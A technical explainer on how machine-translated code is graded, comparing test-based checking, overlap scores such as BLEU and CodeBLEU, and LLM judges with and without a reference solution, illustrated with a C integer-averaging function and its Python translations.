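# Grading machine-translated code with and without a reference solution

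## What a grader of translated code compares

Code translation means converting a program from one programming language into another so that the new program behaves as the old one did. Companies mostly do it to get away from ageing languages, and doing it by hand is slow. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent around $750 million and five years converting its platform from COBOL to Java, according to *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an early neural translator called TransCoder. Large language models (LLMs) now translate code faster than people can check it, so the checking has to be automatic. A grader is any automatic procedure that checks a translation. It may be a set of tests, a formula that scores how similar two texts are, or an LLM judge, which is an LLM prompted to score a program or decide whether it is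 correct.

Little research on LLM judges deals with translated code. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, of which 27 dealt with generated code and two with translated code. Grading generated code is a different problem because the model writes the program from a task stated in prose.

A grader of translated code may have up to three programs to compare. The source program, S, is the original. The candidate translation, T, is the machine translation to be graded. The reference, R, also called a gold solution, is a trusted solution in the target language. T is correct if it is functionally equivalent to S, meaning that both programs give the same output for every valid input. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, but "valid"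 and "output" need more precise definitions. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of program pairs for testing LLMs, adapts the definition to the kind of program. It ignores floating-point rounding errors in graphics-processor code and compares only the designated output registers in assembly code. For programming contests, the problem statement determines which inputs are valid.

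No general procedure can decide whether two programs are functionally equivalent, as Li and colleagues mention in passing. Given any program P, one can write a program that prints 0 and stops, and another that runs P, discards its output, then prints 0 and stops. These two are equivalent exactly when P finishes. So a procedure that decided equivalence for every pair of programs would also decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Proofs are still possible for particular pairs, and some of the assembly pairs in *EquiBench* come with one, but a grader for arbitrary programs must sometimes be wrong or fail to answer.

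### One function and two translations

A very small program is enough to show most of what can go wrong. The source program is a C function that averages two integers:

```c
int avg(int a, int b) { return (a + b) / 2; }
```

Division of integers in C truncates towards zero: it drops the fraction. The average of -3 and 0 is -1.5, so `avg(-3, 0)` returns -1. Python has an integer division as well, with the symbol `//`, but it rounds down, towards negative infinity, and `-3 // 2` is -2. Schultke (2026), in *Integer division*, a proposal to the C++ standards committee, tabulates the rounding rules of some twenty languages; C, C++, Java and Rust are on one side of this divide and Python is on the other. Here are a Python reference and two candidate translations:

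```python
# reference R
def avg(a, b):
    return int((a + b) / 2)

# candidate A
def avg(a, b):
    return (a + b) // 2

# candidate B
def avg(a, b):
    s = a + b
    return s // 2 if s >= 0 else -(-s // 2)
```

In the reference, Python's `/` gives -1.5 and `int()` truncates it to -1. We assume throughout that the sum does not overflow a C integer.

| Call | S (C) | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
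| `avg(3, 0)` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `avg(-4, 0)` | -2 | -2 | -2 | -2 |
| `avg(-3, 0)` | -1 | -1 | **-2** | -1 |

Candidate A differs from the C code by one extra slash and is wrong whenever the sum is negative and odd. Candidate B looks like neither the source program nor the reference, but it is correct for all inputs. The mistake in A is realistic, since the appendix of Lachaux and colleagues' paper presents the same line as an accurate Python translation of a C++ function that returns `(a + b) / 2`.

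Even a reference solution can be trusted only over some range of inputs. *PEP 238* (Zadka and van Rossum, 2001), which gave Python its two division operators, warns that the single slash keeps no more than 53 bits of precision. That is plenty for ordinary 32-bit integers, but with 64-bit integers R would start to give wrong results at very large sums.

### What the grader sees

In reference-based grading, the grader sees T and R, with or without S. In reference-free grading, it sees only S and T.

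A grader that has only R and T measures how close the candidate comes to one accepted answer. The crudest method checks whether the two texts are identical, while BLEU gives partial credit for overlapping sequences of tokens. Lachaux and colleagues instead proposed "computational accuracy", which runs both programs and counts a translation as correct if it returns the same outputs as the reference. They checked this on ten random inputs per function. When their 2020 model translated C++ to Java, 3.1% of its translations were identical to the reference, while 60.9% returned the expected outputs. An exact-match grader would therefore have rejected about 95% of the translations that passed the tests.

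With S and T, the grader compares the candidate directly with the program it is supposed to reproduce. *Kaizen* (2026) does this for scientific software by running a CUDA program and its LLM-made OpenMP translation on the same generated inputs, with a configurable tolerance for floating-point differences. (CUDA and OpenMP are two ways of writing parallel programs.) Nobody has to write a reference, but S must still compile and run, which old code on old machines may not do.

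With all three programs, the grader can use R as a worked answer, while S still defines what counts as correct. For a grader that runs code, R mainly adds a cross-check, because if S and R disagree on some input, R or the test set-up is wrong. An LLM judge might gain more, since R shows it what a correct answer looks like in the target language. How an LLM judge works also limits which programs it can use. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that turn T and R into vectors and score their similarity, without using S. Judges that answer a written prompt get S and T, plus R if the designer includes it.

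Running the programs and reading them yield different kinds of evidence. If a test runs S and T on the same input and the outputs differ, T is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence because it shows only that the programs behave identically on the tested inputs, as *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) points out. Tests of `avg` that use only positive numbers will never catch the error in candidate A. If the arguments are random integers spread evenly around zero, about a quarter of the pairs have a negative odd sum, so ten random pairs miss the error with probability 0.75¹⁰, or roughly 6%. Testing every input is impractical even for this function, because two 32-bit arguments allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take centuries to check at a billion per second.

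*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) tested the published output of eleven C-to-Rust translation systems against the original C programs. All eleven had released defective translations, and the systems' own checks had accepted 86 of them. The records of one system, VERT, included 90 passes from an automated verification tool, but none of those runs had reached the assertion it was meant to check.

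An LLM judge that reads the code needs no compiler or test data, and in principle it can reason about all inputs at once. But it only predicts how the code will behave. To reject candidate A, it has to identify that C and Python round differently and that the difference affects negative odd sums. Designers can combine the two approaches. In one code-generation experiment that He and colleagues describe, giving an LLM judge a tool for executing code raised its agreement with the correct verdicts from below 42% to about 72%.

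### What a reference adds

In translation, the task description is itself a program, S, and running it on any valid input gives the correct output. A correct reference therefore adds no requirements beyond those of S, though it may make the judge's work easier. A judge that compares candidate A with `int((a + b) / 2)` can compare Python with Python, and the call to `int()` is a strong hint that rounding matters. Whether such hints improve verdicts in practice is an empirical question.

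A prose task description, by contrast, can leave the correct output undecided. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), a study of code generation, distinguishes descriptions that are ambiguous (they have more than one reading), contradictory (some of their statements conflict) or incomplete (they leave the response to some inputs undefined). Suppose the task had been "return the average of two integers, as an integer". That sentence doesn't specify what to do with -1.5, so candidates A and B are both reasonable answers. The Python reference settles the question because it truncates, but it is still unclear whether the person who set the task wanted truncation or whoever wrote the reference just happened to write it that way. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) observes that HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench use concise and well-defined task descriptions, so these popular code-generation benchmarks may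 understate the problem.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, put this into a formula for benchmarks in which AI agents modify existing software according to written instructions. They consider the behaviour that the benchmark's tests check, the behaviour that the prompt requires, and the behaviour that the reference exhibits, and assume that each lies inside the next:

tests ⊆ prompt ⊆ reference

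The gap on the left lets bad solutions pass. The gap on the right consists of incidental choices in the reference that the prompt doesn't require. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the prompt requires the agent to write output to a named file but is unclear about what should happen if the file name contains a colon. The reference handles colons, but many of the agents' solutions do not. A grader that tests only for agreement with the reference would penalize those solutions. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues derive each new test from the prompt and use the reference only to confirm that the test's expected result is right.

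For translation the gap on the right should vanish, because S fixes the required behaviour and a correct R has the same behaviour. This holds only if the source language gives S a definite meaning. The 1989 C standard left it to each compiler which way to round an inexact quotient with a negative operand. *Specify truncation for signed integer division* (Gwyn, 1996) proposed ending that freedom. Under the old rule `avg(-3, 0)` could return -1 with one compiler and -2 with another, and candidate A would have been a faithful translation of the program as compiled by the second. S also doesn't specify how readable or fast the translation should be, so a reference can add information that S lacks if the grader is meant to score those qualities too.

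### What a match or a mismatch proves

Functional equivalence is transitive, so if a translation T matches a reference solution R on every valid input, and R matches the source program S on every valid input, then T matches S. A grader can therefore compare T with R without looking at S. This comparison establishes only that T matches R, so someone must have already made sure that R matches S.

If T and R give different outputs on a valid input, T is wrong if R matches S on that input, but may be correct if R does not. For example, if candidate A's line were used as the reference, a grader that compared outputs would reject B, which is correct, and accept any candidate that repeated A's error.

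In code generation, a mismatch is even weaker evidence of an error, because a correct solution can differ from a correct reference. PatchDiff, an earlier tool, compared the behaviour of coding agents' patches (sets of changes to a program) with that of the developers' own patches. Yao and colleagues report that only 28.6% of the divergent patches reviewed were demonstrably wrong, and that most could not be judged right or wrong.

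The chain from T to R to S weakens when "same output" means "nearly the same output", as it must for floating-point numbers. If T's output is within 0.01 of R's, and R's is within 0.01 of S's, then T's may differ from S's by as much as 0.02. The chain also doesn't cover surface similarity, the likeness of two programs in tokens, names or structure. Candidate A, for example, resembles both S and R but is equivalent to neither.

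### How to tell whether a grader is any good

Researchers evaluate a grader by measuring its agreement with a standard, usually test results or human ratings. For graders that answer yes or no, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Accuracy counts two kinds of error the same, though their consequences are very different. A false acceptance is a wrong translation graded as correct, such as a pass for candidate A, and it puts a bug into the new software. A false rejection is a correct translation graded as wrong, such as a fail for candidate B, and it wastes somebody's time.

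Suppose a translator produces 100 programs, of which 90 are correct. One judge accepts all 100. Another rejects 8 of the 10 wrong translations, but also rejects 9 of the 90 correct ones.

| | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 |
| Discriminates | 89% | 2 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

The judge that accepts everything has the higher accuracy. On a balanced set of 50 correct and 50 wrong translations, it would score 50% and the other judge 85%. That ranking is better, but coin-flipping would also score 50%, so accuracy still doesn't show that the first judge accepts everything. Sun and colleagues found a real example among the older models they tested on pairs of human-written contest programs. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, from 2024, was 51% accurate on balanced data. Across programming languages, it was right on essentially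 all the equivalent pairs but only 1 to 2% of the non-equivalent ones.

Many graders give a score instead of a verdict, and then the usual measure is a correlation coefficient, which runs from -1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). There are three in common use:

- Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between the grader's scores and the standard. Some papers, Wang and colleagues' among them, multiply it by 100.
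- Spearman correlation replaces each score by its rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) and then computes Pearson on the ranks, so only the order matters.
- Kendall correlation goes through all pairs of translations. It takes the number of pairs that the grader and the standard put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. (Ties need a correction.)

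If human raters score five translations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scores them 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the order is the same, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1. Pearson is only 0.89 because the judge's last score is too high to fall on a straight line with the others. If the judge swaps its two lowest scores, Spearman falls to 0.9 and Kendall to 0.8, since nine pairs are in the right order and one is in the wrong order. The three measures are therefore not interchangeable, and a Kendall of 0.8 in one study doesn't necessarily show weaker agreement than a Spearman of 0.9 in another.

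A judge that gives every translation the same score has an undefined correlation, because the calculation divides by zero. Correlation therefore reveals a judge that accepts everything, which accuracy can miss. But correlation doesn't detect a constant shift in scores. Adding 20 points to every score leaves all three coefficients unchanged and lets more of the wrong translations reach the user's pass mark.

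## Scoring by overlap with a reference, BLEU and CodeBLEU

For years, researchers mostly graded translated code by comparing its text with the text of a reference. They ran neither program and did not use the source program in the score. The usual formula, BLEU, came from the translation of human languages. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as a cheap substitute for human raters, who could take months to evaluate a translation system. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. This assumption is reasonable for English prose but riskier for programs, because two correct solutions may have little text in common and one wrong character can change the result.

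### The BLEU formula

BLEU first splits the candidate and the reference into tokens, which are words in prose, and names, numbers, operators and brackets in code. An n-gram is n consecutive tokens. The n-gram precision pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

Repeating words from the reference would inflate a candidate's precision, so BLEU clips each n-gram's count at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of the candidate "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". All seven words of the candidate occur in the reference, so its precision would be 7/7 without clipping. Clipping lowers it to 2/7 because "the" occurs only twice in the reference.

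A very short candidate could also get a high precision, because it contains few n-grams that could be wrong. The brevity penalty BP corrects for this. If the candidate has c tokens and the reference has r, then

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The score is the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4, multiplied by the penalty:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU scores range from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100. Long candidates need no separate penalty because extra tokens already lower the precision.

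Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. They add up the n-gram counts of all the sentences before dividing, and they warn that scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgement. Across five translators of Chinese news (three programs and two people), BLEU scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of native English speakers, because errors on individual sentences largely averaged out. A grader that has to accept or reject a single translation does not benefit from this averaging.

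### BLEU on the averaging function

The averaging function from the previous section is small enough to score by hand. The body of the Python reference is `return int((a + b) / 2)`. Candidate A, which is wrong for negative odd sums, has `return (a + b) // 2`. Candidate B, which is always correct, has two lines: `s = a + b` and `return s // 2 if s >= 0 else -(-s // 2)`. Each name, number, operator (including `//`) and bracket is one token, and line breaks don't count. The reference has 11 tokens, A has 8 and B has 21.

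The third candidate in the table, `return (a + b) / 2`, was TransCoder's first attempt at a C++ function just like this one, according to Lachaux and colleagues. It keeps the fraction, so it is wrong for every odd sum, positive or negative.

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 7/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| B (correct) | 7/21 | 3/20 | 1/19 | 0/18 | 1 | 0 |
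| TransCoder's first attempt (wrong) | 8/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The only token of A that doesn't match is `//`, the error, and BLEU gives it no more weight than any other token. Of A's seven token pairs, `return (`, `) //` and `// 2` fail to match. A is also shorter than the reference, so BLEU multiplies its score by a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 11/8), or 0.69.

In B, the matching tokens are `return`, `a`, `+`, `b`, `2` and the two brackets. B contains a second `2`, but the reference has only one, so clipping leaves the second out of the count. The matching pairs are `a +`, `+ b` and `2 )`. No run of four tokens matches, which makes the geometric mean zero. Many implementations replace such zeros with a small positive number, but B still scores far below A.

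BLEU thus ranks the three candidates in reverse order of quality, with the worst first and the only correct one last. The scores also depend on how much boilerplate the grader includes. Including the identical first line, `def avg(a, b):`, raises A to 0.63 and B to 0.31.

### One developer's ratings of Java-to-C# translations

One toy function is weak evidence of how well BLEU works on real code. In *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*, Tran et al. (2019) collected 34,209 pairs of methods from nine open-source projects that developers had ported by hand from Java to C#. They used these pairs to train and test three translators, which are all now obsolete. lpSMT treats code as a plain sequence of tokens and translates it phrase by phrase. mppSMT translates a program's syntactic units and then assembles them. GNMT is Google's neural system for translating human languages.

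For each translator, a developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages rated 375 randomly chosen translations from 0 to 4, with the Java source and the C# reference at hand. A 4 meant the translation did the same thing as the reference. The lower grades recorded whether the developer would bother to repair the code: 3 for yes, 2 for undecided, 1 for no, and 0 for code better rewritten from scratch.

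The correlation between BLEU and these ratings was 0.523 for mppSMT, 0.570 for lpSMT and 0.658 for GNMT. Tran and colleagues call this weak, though it is clearly above zero. The ratings may be somewhat unreliable, because they come from one person, who made 2,250 of them in about 45 hours, an average of 72 seconds each.

The counterexamples don't depend on statistics, and I find it hard to argue with them.

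In one example, a C# constructor has to pass two arguments to its parent class, and lpSMT put an opening brace between them. The result doesn't compile, but its BLEU score is 0.673. In another, mppSMT wrote an ordinary counting loop where the reference loops over the elements directly. The developer gave this translation full marks, but its BLEU score is 0.4.

That score was low partly because the tokenizer treated `IsSimilar(` in the translation as one token and `IsSimilar (` in the reference as two. Jiao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the same problem in *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Translation* and put spaces between all tokens before computing BLEU. BLEU scores computed with different tokenization are therefore not comparable.

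Tran and colleagues also exploited the fact that BLEU ignores where an n-gram occurs. If the reference is `A B C D`, the candidates `A B E C D` and `C D E A B` get the same score. So they built a deliberately bad translator that rearranges the phrases in mppSMT's output without changing the BLEU score. The two systems had identical average BLEU scores, but the average human rating fell by 0.268 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one grade out of four. One might expect a larger drop, since the published example has the method's name at the end of the code. Perhaps many of the methods were too short to scramble much, or the developer who rated them was lenient.

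They proposed RUBY as a replacement. It compares graphs of the dependencies between statements if both programs yield one, syntax trees if they don't, and plain text as a last resort. RUBY's correlation with the ratings averaged 0.775, against 0.583 for BLEU. For mppSMT, the graph comparison alone reached 0.910, but it worked for only 239 of the 375 translations. Code has to be in fairly good shape to yield a graph, so the 0.910 leaves out many of the worst failures.

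### CodeBLEU

A year later, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, put text and structure into one weighted sum:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted n-gram match + γ × syntax-tree match + δ × data-flow match

The four weights are usually 0.25 each. The first part is ordinary BLEU, and the other three work as follows:

- The weighted n-gram match looks at single tokens only, and keywords such as `int` or `return` count five times as much as other tokens.
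- The syntax-tree match parses both programs into trees and removes the leaves, which hold the names. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate, so renaming a variable costs nothing.
- The data-flow match represents each program as a graph of its variables, with arrows showing where each value comes from. It is the share of the reference's data-flow relations that also occur in the candidate.

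The last part catches some errors that the others miss. In one example, a function that should compute a mean returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the trees match perfectly, but the data flow differs. But the data-flow graph doesn't record which operator combines the values, so replacing `/` with `//` leaves it unchanged. Candidate A has this kind of error.

The paper includes two worked examples. One candidate converts its result to the wrong type, uses an undeclared variable, and lacks a closing brace. It can't compile, yet it scores 69.73 on CodeBLEU and 75.43 on BLEU. The other candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. Its CodeBLEU is 84 or 88 (the paper gives both figures). The correct candidate scores higher here, but a pass mark that separates the two would have to fall within a gap of less than 20 points.

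To test CodeBLEU against human opinion, Ren and colleagues had ten people who knew Java and C# rate translations of 50 functions on a scale of 1 to 5. The translations came from three systems of the time and human programmers. The automatic scores are averages over 500 functions.

| Translator | BLEU | Identical to reference | CodeBLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 44.5 | 13.2% | 45.7 | 3.25 |
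| Transformer | 54.8 | 31.8% | 61.1 | 3.77 |
| Transformer with CodeBERT | 80.2 | 60.2% | 82.7 | 4.04 |
| Human programmers | 81.1 | 63.5% | 84.8 | 4.25 |

The Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.940 for BLEU, 0.968 for exact match and 0.970 for CodeBLEU, and Ren and colleagues conclude that CodeBLEU agrees best with people. Each coefficient is calculated from only four data points, one for each row of the table, so the differences between the three mean very little. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.940 runs from about -0.2 to almost 1. All three measures ranked the translators in the same order as the raters did, so each would have a rank correlation of exactly 1.

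Ren and colleagues criticise exact match as too strict, but it does about as well as CodeBLEU here. The syntax-tree match (0.977) and the data-flow match (0.974) each did slightly better alone than the full CodeBLEU formula. The study supports using these scores to rank translators that differ widely in quality. It offers no evidence on single translations, because the correlations compare only averages.

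### TransCoder and computational accuracy

Lachaux and colleagues had stopped relying on overlap in the same year. To measure computational accuracy, they wrote a script for each function containing the reference, a slot for the candidate and the ten test inputs.

The inputs must be chosen with some care. One function in Lachaux and colleagues' test set decides whether a number, written as a string, is divisible by 13. With strings of random letters, the answer would nearly always be "no", so a candidate that always returned "no" would pass. They therefore used only digits in some of the strings. They also checked by hand every script that produced the same output on all ten inputs.

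TransCoder's results cover six directions of translation:

| Direction | Identical to reference | BLEU | Expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7% | 97.0 | 80.9% |
| C++ to Java | 3.1% | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% |
| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% |
| Python to C++ | 4.9% | 65.4 | 32.2% |
| Python to Java | 0.8% | 64.6 | 24.7% |

In every translation direction, including C++ to Java, an exact-match grader would have rejected roughly 70 to 97% of the translations that passed.

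The case against BLEU is less clear-cut. In Lachaux and colleagues' table, BLEU and computational accuracy rank all six directions identically, with a Pearson correlation of 0.98, although the paper says the two do not correlate well. These are again only a few averages, this time for a single model. A better objection is that BLEU is a poor guide to how much of the code works. C++ to Java scores 85, yet 27% of those translations don't compile. The last four directions are within six BLEU points of each other, but their pass rates range from 25 to 45%.

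BLEU can also rank two models wrongly. Jiao and colleagues tested older translation models on Java functions that need only simple token replacements to become Python. TransCoder had a higher BLEU score than CodeT5, 86.3 against 82.7, but only 57.6% of TransCoder's translations passed the tests, compared with 88.0% of CodeT5's. On similarly easy Java-to-C++ functions, they got a BLEU score of about 90 by copying the Java code unchanged.

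Computational accuracy still depends on the reference being right. Lachaux and colleagues checked each script by putting the reference in the candidate's place, so that it was compared with itself. This exposes crashes and random behaviour, but a reference that differs from the source program would still pass. Jiao and colleagues note that nobody had verified TransCoder's references with tests. For their own benchmark, G-TransEval, they wrote tests by hand and made sure every reference passes them.

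### Better translators and subtler errors

Most of these results come from translators that often produced broken code. Overlap scores have a harder job when the failures are well-formed programs.

*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on benchmarks with both tests and human-written references. On G-TransEval, the average pass rate was 34% for VIM-PT, a small model trained for translation, and 94% for UniTrans, which uses tests to check and repair GPT-3.5's output. Yet their CodeBLEU scores were close. All the LLMs tested except DeepSeek-V4-Flash date from 2024 or earlier.

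Fan and colleagues then separated the outputs that passed the tests from those that failed. For the older learned models, the passing outputs scored 16 to 28 CodeBLEU points higher on average. For the LLM-based methods, the difference was only 9.5 to 13 points. They take this as a sign that LLMs translate based on what a program does instead of line by line. Another explanation may be that when LLMs fail, they more often produce tidy code with one mistake, like candidate A. Both could be true, and either would mean that overlap becomes less informative as translators improve.

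*ConsistencyChecker* (2025), a method for measuring how consistent a model's outputs are, provides some support for the second explanation. The paper reports that BLEU was unexpectedly useful on programming tasks, and suggests that the programs in its experiment were either fully working, entirely different or impossible to run. Overlap can separate working code from badly broken code, but it is less reliable when the code is almost correct.

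The most direct recent test is *Beyond BLEU* (Näumann, Keidel and colleagues, 2026), which studies lifting, the translation of machine code back into a higher-level form. The researchers generated 1,024 random C programs with Csmith, a tool for testing compilers, and compiled each one to x86 assembly twice, once without optimization and once with heavy optimization. Meta's LLM Compiler, a model from 2024, then translated the assembly into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler. The researchers compiled and ran the result, and compared its checksum with the original program's.

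The checksum is computed from intermediate values, so an error in the middle of a program is likely to change it. By this standard the model translated 33% of the unoptimized programs correctly and 63% of the optimized ones. Among the outputs that compiled, the similarity scores of right and wrong translations were almost the same:

| Programs | Measure | Mean, correct | Mean, wrong | Correlation with correctness |
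|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | -0.03 |
| Unoptimized | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | -0.05 |
| Optimized | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Optimized | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

A version of BLEU that counts only single tokens did worst, with a correlation of -0.13 on the unoptimized programs. The scores of passing and failing programs also overlapped heavily, with programs scoring above 0.9 frequently failing and programs scoring below 0.7 often passing.

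Näumann and colleagues compared the original assembly code with the result of compiling the model's translation back into assembly. The original takes the place of a human-written R and is correct by definition. Even so, they found that two programs in the same language can have very similar text and behave differently, or have very different text and behave the same. This finding also applies to scores that use a human reference. In one of their examples, a lifter mistakes an instruction that computes an address for one that loads from memory, which is the assembly equivalent of confusing `/` with `//`.

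The exact correlations don't apply to human-written references. Compilers rearrange code for reasons unrelated to a programmer's style, and random C programs don't look like code a person would write. Näumann and colleagues also left out translations that failed to compile, the failures that overlap is most likely to catch. Fan and colleagues included them, which may be one reason they found a larger difference.

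Code generation shows much the same pattern with newer models. *CONCUR* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, on concurrent programs, which do several things at once. Correct programs had a somewhat higher median CodeBLEU (0.536) than incorrect ones, but many incorrect programs scored above that median. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, scored about 0.47 to 0.50 even though very few of its programs were correct.

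### Remaining uses of overlap scores

Overlap scores are quick to compute, and they work on code that can't be run, such as a fragment or a program with a missing library. They are most defensible for comparing systems whose scores differ widely on a large test set. In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues (2022) investigated how wide the difference has to be. Their evidence comes from code generation with the models of that time, and they judged the scores against developers' ratings of how helpful each program was.

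On CoNaLa, a collection of short Python answers to Stack Overflow questions, none of the six measures tested could reliably show which of two models people preferred when the scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100. On a second dataset, whose programs all have nearly the same structure, a 2-point difference was enough. The threshold evidently depends on the data, so these numbers may not hold for translation. Still, TransCoder beat CodeT5 by only 3.6 points on BLEU while passing far fewer tests, and that lead is below the 5-point threshold. ChrF, which compares sequences of characters, and ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest common subsequence, did better than BLEU and CodeBLEU.

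Where tests are available, some researchers use them to judge whether code is correct and use CodeBLEU only to describe the code. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Translation with Verified Multi-Semantic Representations* (2026), a translation counts as successful only if it passes all the tests, and CodeBLEU indicates how closely its structure and data flow match the reference's. This can be useful if, for example, a team wants the new program to keep the layout its maintainers are used to.

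Surface similarity is also useful for studying other graders. An LLM judge may be more inclined to accept a wrong program that looks like a correct one. Researchers can measure that resemblance with CodeBLEU and compare it with the judge's errors, as the PolyHuman study of equivalence across languages does.

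## Judges without a reference compared with human raters on CodeTransOcean

Wang and colleagues tested how well LLM judges grade translations without a reference, using models from 2024 or earlier. They had two people rate 150 translations and compared the ratings with the scores of 18 automatic graders. The best graders were LLM judges without a reference, which agreed with the raters far more closely than any grader with a reference did. The survey by He and colleagues bases its discussion of translated code on this study alone.

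### The programs, the raters and the graders

*CodeTransOcean* (Yan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced a large benchmark for code translation. Wang and colleagues drew 50 source programs at random from its MultilingualTrans subset. They used only Java, Python, C and C++, which the raters knew, and programs of at most 1,536 tokens. For each program, they picked three translators at random from twelve code models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters.

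The two raters could see both the source program and the reference. They gave each translation one score from 1 to 5 for consistency with the source program and another for readability and idiomatic usage. They then gave an overall score, which didn't have to be the average of the first two. The final human score is the mean of the raters' overall scores.

The LLM judges got the source program, the candidate translation and the same criteria, but no reference. The two large judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2.5, both from 2024. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o in three ways:

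- With a single prompt, the model scores each criterion and then gives an overall score.
- In G-Eval, the model first writes out the steps of the evaluation. It then scores the translation 20 times with some randomness, and the final score is the average.
- In BatchEval, the model scores ten translations in one prompt, and the whole procedure runs for five rounds with different batches.

The smaller judges included two general models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and two models fine-tuned from them to grade text, Auto-J and Prometheus 2.

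### Agreement with the raters

The table shows each grader's correlation with the human scores, multiplied by 100. S is the source program, T is the candidate translation, and R is the reference.

| Grader | Sees | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEval (GPT-4o) | S, T | 81.32 | 73.67 |
| GPT-4o, single prompt | S, T | 79.11 | 70.67 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4o) | S, T | 77.14 | 68.96 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | S, T | 70.27 | 62.43 |
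| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | S, T | 46.26 | 33.10 |
| Prometheus 2 | S, T | 39.25 | 32.42 |
| Mixtral | S, T | 34.07 | 24.67 |
| Auto-J | S, T | 14.43 | 20.99 |
| Llama 2 | S, T | 1.03 | 2.61 |
| FFLM | S, T | 29.37 | 34.03 |
| GPTScore | S, T, R | 34.77 | 33.53 |
| ChrF++ | T, R | 34.23 | 31.30 |
| BERTScore | T, R | 32.49 | 27.72 |
| METEOR | T, R | 31.79 | 22.48 |
| ROUGE-L | T, R | 28.57 | 28.55 |
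| BLEU | T, R | 28.08 | 31.12 |
| MoverScore | T, R | 26.22 | 28.29 |
| CrystalBLEU | T, R | 25.26 | 23.63 |
| One rater against the other | S, T, R | 85.86 | 83.07 |

The gap between the large judges and the overlap scores is too wide to be explained by sampling error. If the 150 translations were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 75 to 86 for BatchEval and from 19 to 48 for ChrF++. The real intervals are somewhat wider because the three translations of each program share its difficulties. The differences between the three uses of GPT-4o are much too small to rank them. G-Eval did slightly worse than the single prompt, although it used 20 times as many answers.

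Wang and colleagues call BatchEval's result near-human because its correlation with the average of two raters' scores, 81.32, is not far below the correlation between the two raters, 85.86. This comparison slightly favors BatchEval, because averaged scores are less noisy than a single rater's. If both raters spread their scores equally widely, BatchEval's average correlation with a single rater would be about 78. The gap is also larger on the rank-based measures, with a Kendall correlation of 59.80 for BatchEval and 72.26 between the raters.

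The small judges did much worse. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, with 16 billion parameters, reached 46.26, and Llama 2 was useless. Fine-tuning for grading text helped only modestly. Formatting may partly explain the poor results, because Wang and colleagues gave a score of -1 to any answer without a usable number, and a few such scores on a five-point scale can badly distort a correlation. Auto-J and Llama 2 were also run without the criteria, which didn't fit Auto-J's prompt template.

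### References from Rosetta Code

Wang and colleagues attribute the overlap scores' poor performance to the references. Models often copy the source program's statements and change only what the target language requires, while the reference may be implemented differently and may even behave differently. A faithful translation can therefore share little text with the reference.

The origin of the references makes this plausible. Yan and colleagues collected them from Rosetta Code, a website that presents solutions to the same tasks in as many languages as possible. The C and Python solutions to a task can therefore be written separately from the same prose description, without either being translated from the other, and nobody there has to make sure that R matches S. Yan and colleagues inspected 1,000 samples from each of their datasets and report that the paired programs are functionally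 identical, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that a reference's output "could differ slightly" from the source program's.

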